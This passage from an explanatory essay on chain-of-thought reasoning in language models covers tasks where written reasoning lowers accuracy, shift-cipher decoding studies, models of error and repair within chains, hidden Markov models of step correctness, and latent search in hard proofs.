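| Grammar (accuracy) | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Grammar (accuracy) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
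| Faces (accuracy) | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Faces (accuracy) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Vehicles (passes needed) | GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Vehicles (passes needed) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |

When GPT-4o answered directly, it labeled every vehicle correctly by the second or third pass. With chains, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score that the 80% rule gives, even though its prompt already contained all the correct labels. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on a sample of the grammar problems, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o without chains. These are different models, so the written reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

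The tasks that people do worse after deliberating are an imperfect guide to where chains of thought hurt models. On three other tasks of this kind, chains did not consistently hurt performance. GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logically inconsistent statements rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set. Liu and colleagues had predicted that these three tasks would differ from the ones where chains hurt, reasoning that the models started near chance on the logic task and don't share the human limits that matter in the other two.

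*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy on a broader group of tasks, in which a model has to work out a rule from examples that show only inputs and outputs, then apply it to a new case. Across 16 models and nine datasets, direct answers were on average 5.1 points more accurate than answers given after a chain of thought. On the two datasets where the effect of the number of examples could be tested, the gap widened as examples were added.

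The models were weakest at stating the rule. On MiniSCAN, a small translation task, they both stated and applied the rule correctly in only 5.3% of cases, but answered correctly after a chain in 16.7%. This means that many correct answers followed a wrong statement of the rule.

### Which of these losses fit the view

The latent-variable model can account for some cases where chain-of-thought prompting lowers accuracy. Hu's theorem about worked examples allows uninformative steps to hurt on particular tasks. A single sampled chain can also be unlucky, in which case exploring several should recover the lost accuracy. But for GPT-4o on the grammar task, tree-of-thought prompting, which has the model explore several lines of reasoning, raised accuracy only from 62.5% to 64.6%, still about 30 points below direct answers.

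If the loss remains after averaging over many chains, the marginal distribution over answers must be worse than the direct answer. Suppose a model guesses a rule's next output correctly 70% of the time without stating the rule. When it writes a chain, it states the right rule with probability 0.3 and then answers correctly with probability 0.9. After a wrong rule, it answers correctly with probability 0.2. The marginal probability of a correct answer is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, compared with 0.7 for answering directly. The formula fits both this model and one that gains from chains, so it can't be used to predict whether chains will help.

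Zheng and colleagues also found evidence against an ideal version of the view. They had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down to one before answering. A sonnet contains no information about the rule, so for an ideal reasoner p(A | Q, T) would equal p(A | Q). But accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. When the researchers placed real chains before the examples instead of after them, accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of direct answers. Part of the harm therefore comes from the distance a chain puts between the examples and the answer. The network is sensitive to this distance, which the sum over chains doesn't predict.

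Reasoning models have the same problem. On three of these datasets, DeepSeek R1 averaged 26.8% and used about 13 times as many tokens as DeepSeek V3, which averaged 26.5% when answering directly.

Reasoning models need no instruction to think step by step, so later tests compare modes or amounts of reasoning. Comparing reasoning with direct answers is also hard, because these models may reason even when asked to answer directly, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). On the commonsense questions of *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped where the literal reading of a remark was misleading, but it hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the intuitive answer was sometimes right.

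In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models failed more often when they reasoned longer about what other people believe. Capping the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, so the extra reasoning caused some of them, and harder questions can't fully explain the correlation.

A chain can also change what a model does before it answers. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that called a code tool correctly when its thinking was off. With thinking on, it tried to do the computation in its chain and confidently gave a wrong result.

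### Does a correct procedure work for every answer?

A model that has learned a procedure should carry it out equally well whether the result is a familiar word or a meaningless string. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW. The model decodes one letter per line in its chain of thought, then joins the letters. The answers had seven letters and ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

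Without chains, GPT-4 got nothing right at most of the 25 shifts. With them it averaged 32%. It was almost perfect when the same problem used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the underlying arithmetic. Three things influenced its accuracy with letters:

- **Noise within each step.** Accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12 and recovered toward 25, since moving 25 places back is the same as moving one place forward. Each letter seems to require hidden operations that can go wrong.
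- **Memorization.** Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which takes the most operations but is by far the most common in internet text, where people use it to hide spoilers.
- **Probability of the output.** At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most common words but only 26% of the least probable strings.

The latent-variable formula helps locate the third influence. It could act on the chain, through p(T | Q), or on the final joining of the letters, through p(A | Q, T). Counts from the paper, regrouped here, separate the two:

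| Out of 100 strings | Chain right | Answer right | Wrong chain, right answer | Right chain, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 4, common words | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| Shift 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| Shift 13, common words | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| Shift 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |

The chains were about equally accurate for words and nonsense, but the accuracy of the answers differed by 44 or 45 points. In these cases, the probability of the output affected accuracy almost entirely at the last step. The paper says that answers were generally less accurate than the letters in the chain, but in this table that is true only for nonsense at a shift of 4.

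A Bayesian who knows that the chain contains errors would make similar corrections. Suppose the decoded letters are S, T, A and Z. If STAY is 1,000 times as common as STAZ, and a final Y turns into a Z one time in 50, the odds favor STAY by about 20 to 1. This correction helps with ordinary text but hurts when a tester picks nonsense strings. So the sum over chains can account for the result only if we drop the assumptions that the answer follows the chain's literal meaning and that the question affects the answer only through the chain. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 could probably also go straight from the coded text to the word from memory, which would explain 55 correct answers after wrong chains.

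GPT-4's accuracy still depended on the letters in the chain. When it was prompted to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to roughly the level of direct answers.

Reasoning training reduced the effect of output probability but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable, and it used more tokens on the improbable ones. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) had models write general instructions for the shift cipher from examples and then follow them. Accuracy improved most at rare shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. The instructions also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at low reasoning effort.

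### When a chain can go back

The assumption that step errors multiply predicts that long chains will almost always fail. It fits the least-to-most results on joining letters well, but in that task no later request corrects an earlier one. Reasoning models often revise earlier steps. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) treats a chain as a mixture of ordinary steps, steps that flag an error, and steps that replace the faulty step.

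A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let e be the probability that a correct line of reasoning goes wrong at the next step, and c the probability that a wrong one gets repaired. A chain that starts correctly is correct after n steps with probability

Pₙ = c / (c + e) + e / (c + e) × (1 − c − e)ⁿ

With c = 0, the probability that a chain is correct after n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.01, 37% of chains are still correct after 100 steps and fewer than 1% after 500. If c is 0.2 instead, the probability levels off at 0.2 / 0.21, or about 95%.

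Experiments disagree on how large c is. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the chains of DeepSeek's R1 models. On GSM8K problems, the models left the error in the chain but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%, so most of the repair did not appear in the text.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) is more pessimistic. It examined errors that the models made themselves and found that when the first step was wrong, the final answer usually was too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* likewise attributes little of the benefit of thinking to recovery. When a small model's thinking mode was turned on, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. Nearly all of this increase came from responses that would otherwise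 not have been likely to succeed at any point.

These findings are compatible because researchers often plant errors in problems that the model can solve, while a model's own bad first step is a sign that the problem is hard for it. The repair rate c therefore varies from problem to problem, and using a single value will overestimate recovery on the hard ones.

### Hidden Markov models of correctness

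The formula for Pₙ uses an unobserved variable, whether the reasoning is currently correct. *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* (Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, ICML 2026) treats this variable as the hidden state of a hidden Markov model. In such a model, the hidden state at each step depends only on the previous state and produces an observable signal. Here the signal is an estimate of the language model's confidence in the step.

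Suppose a step is correct with probability 0.9 if the previous step was correct and 0.1 if it was wrong. The first step is correct with probability 0.9, and confidence is high on 90% of correct steps and 40% of wrong ones. After three high scores in a row, the third step is correct with probability 0.93. If only the second score is low, that probability drops to 0.70. Later scores also change the estimates for earlier steps. Given the first two scores, high then low, the second step is correct with probability 0.51, and a high third score raises this to 0.66.

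A chain of N steps has 2ᴺ possible patterns of right and wrong steps. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) also attach a hidden correctness variable to every step, and search the patterns for good ones. A hidden Markov model can sum over all the patterns exactly in time proportional to N, because each state depends only on the one before it. But this sum covers only one written chain, and summing over all the chains the language model might have written is still intractable.

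Saravanakumar and colleagues report that the method's calibration error (the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy) on MATH and GSM8K was 76% lower than that of the best simpler rule. Using the method to decide when to reconsider a step raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points but took twice the usual number of tokens.

The method is limited by the quality of its signals. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated their confidence at 4.87 out of 5 for correct chains and 4.55 for wrong ones. A simple classifier using the network's internal states distinguished them far better, ranking a correct chain above a wrong one 95% of the time. The researchers tried four ways of using these internal signals to fix the errors, and none worked.

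### Accuracy against chain length

Accuracy often rises with the length of a chain and then falls. This need not contradict the assumption that errors multiply. Suppose splitting a problem into n steps makes each step easier, so that its error rate is 0.5/n² + 0.01. The first part shrinks as the steps get smaller, while the second is a fixed risk of a slip:

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
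|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that all are right | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

According to Guo and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly explain the curve by error rates that depend on subtask difficulty, and find that the best chain length gets shorter as models improve. Guo and colleagues attribute the curve to limits on the network's attention, which would make errors more frequent as the text grows even if the subtasks stay equally hard.

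Comparisons of natural chains are weaker evidence of the effect of length. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which wrong responses to hard problems were more than three times as long as correct ones and switched between approaches about five times as often. Those models may have failed because they kept abandoning promising ideas, or they may have written more because they were stuck. The 2026 survey describes reasoning models that write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for little gain.

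### Solutions without the search

So far the chain T has stood for the steps that lead to an answer. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong variable for hard problems, because published solutions leave out the search that produced them.

Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A finite set of points lies in the plane, with no three on one line. A line through one of the points turns clockwise about it until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and the process continues forever. Contestants had to show that, for some starting point and line, every point becomes a pivot infinitely often.

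Assume the number of points is odd, and start with a line that has equally many points on each side. Changing pivots doesn't alter this balance. Each of the other points also has a balanced line through it, and there is only one balanced line in any given direction. When the windmill reaches the direction of a point's balanced line, it must therefore pass through that point.

The start of the solution doesn't explain why anyone would begin with a balanced line. Xiang and colleagues say that most contestants tried standard tools such as convex hulls, without success, and that those who succeeded experimented with the geometry. The published proof omits both the failed attempts and the experiments.

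For ordinary problems, Xiang and colleagues accept the usual formula, which they credit to Phan. In the present notation, with sums for their integrals, it is

p_data(A | Q) = Σ_T p_data(A | Q, T) × Πₜ p_data(Tₜ | T₁, …, Tₜ₋₁, Q)

The subscript indicates the process that produced the training text. For hard problems they add latent thoughts Z = z₁, …, z_K, which come before the whole solution:

p_data(A, T | Q) = Σ_Z p_data(A, T | Q, Z) × Πₖ p_data(zₖ | z₁, …, zₖ₋₁, Q)

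They call Z the Meta Chain-of-Thought and propose training models on it, for instance on records of searches that include dead ends.

Xiang and colleagues say that people don't produce hard solutions from left to right. Their claim is about how people find solutions, since the chain rule lets us write any distribution over texts from left to right. The first sentence of the windmill proof has a well-defined probability given the question, but computing it may require having already found the proof, which a network can't do in one pass. The same limit on computation explains why direct answers fail.

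Their main evidence is a set of token counts from a benchmark of competition mathematics. On the easiest problems, OpenAI's o1 models used about as many tokens as the human solutions. On harder problems they used many more, and their lead over most other models grew. Those other models wrote solutions of roughly human length at every level of difficulty. The counts are consistent with a search, but OpenAI did not reveal the text, so nobody outside the company could check whether it contained one.

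The paper's claims about what models can't do are out of date. In early 2025, it described leading models as struggling with the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The models had no published proof to imitate, so some part of the process must have searched for one. That fits the argument of Xiang and colleagues, but the search could have taken place in long chains, in many separate attempts or in the network's internal states.

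### Does another latent variable save the view?

When a model writes out its search, the dead ends and the final solution are both text between the question and the answer. Z and T together then form one longer chain, and the original formula applies to it without the new variable. R1-Zero showed that reinforcement learning can also produce such chains without examples of them.

Z is useful when it refers to the unrecorded work behind a textbook solution, because we can then predict that a model trained only on finished solutions should fall further behind one trained to search as problems get harder. An experiment could test this by giving both models the same problems and the same amount of computation. The hidden Markov model can be tested too. If a low score at one step didn't help predict whether later steps were correct, treating each step separately would work just as well.

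The general formula cannot fail in this way, because the sum can still match any distribution of answers after one adds a variable for the task, the correctness of each step or the search. A further variable could represent, after the fact, the misleading rule that GPT-4o followed with the vehicles. Liu and colleagues predicted that loss from experiments on people, without using the sum over chains.
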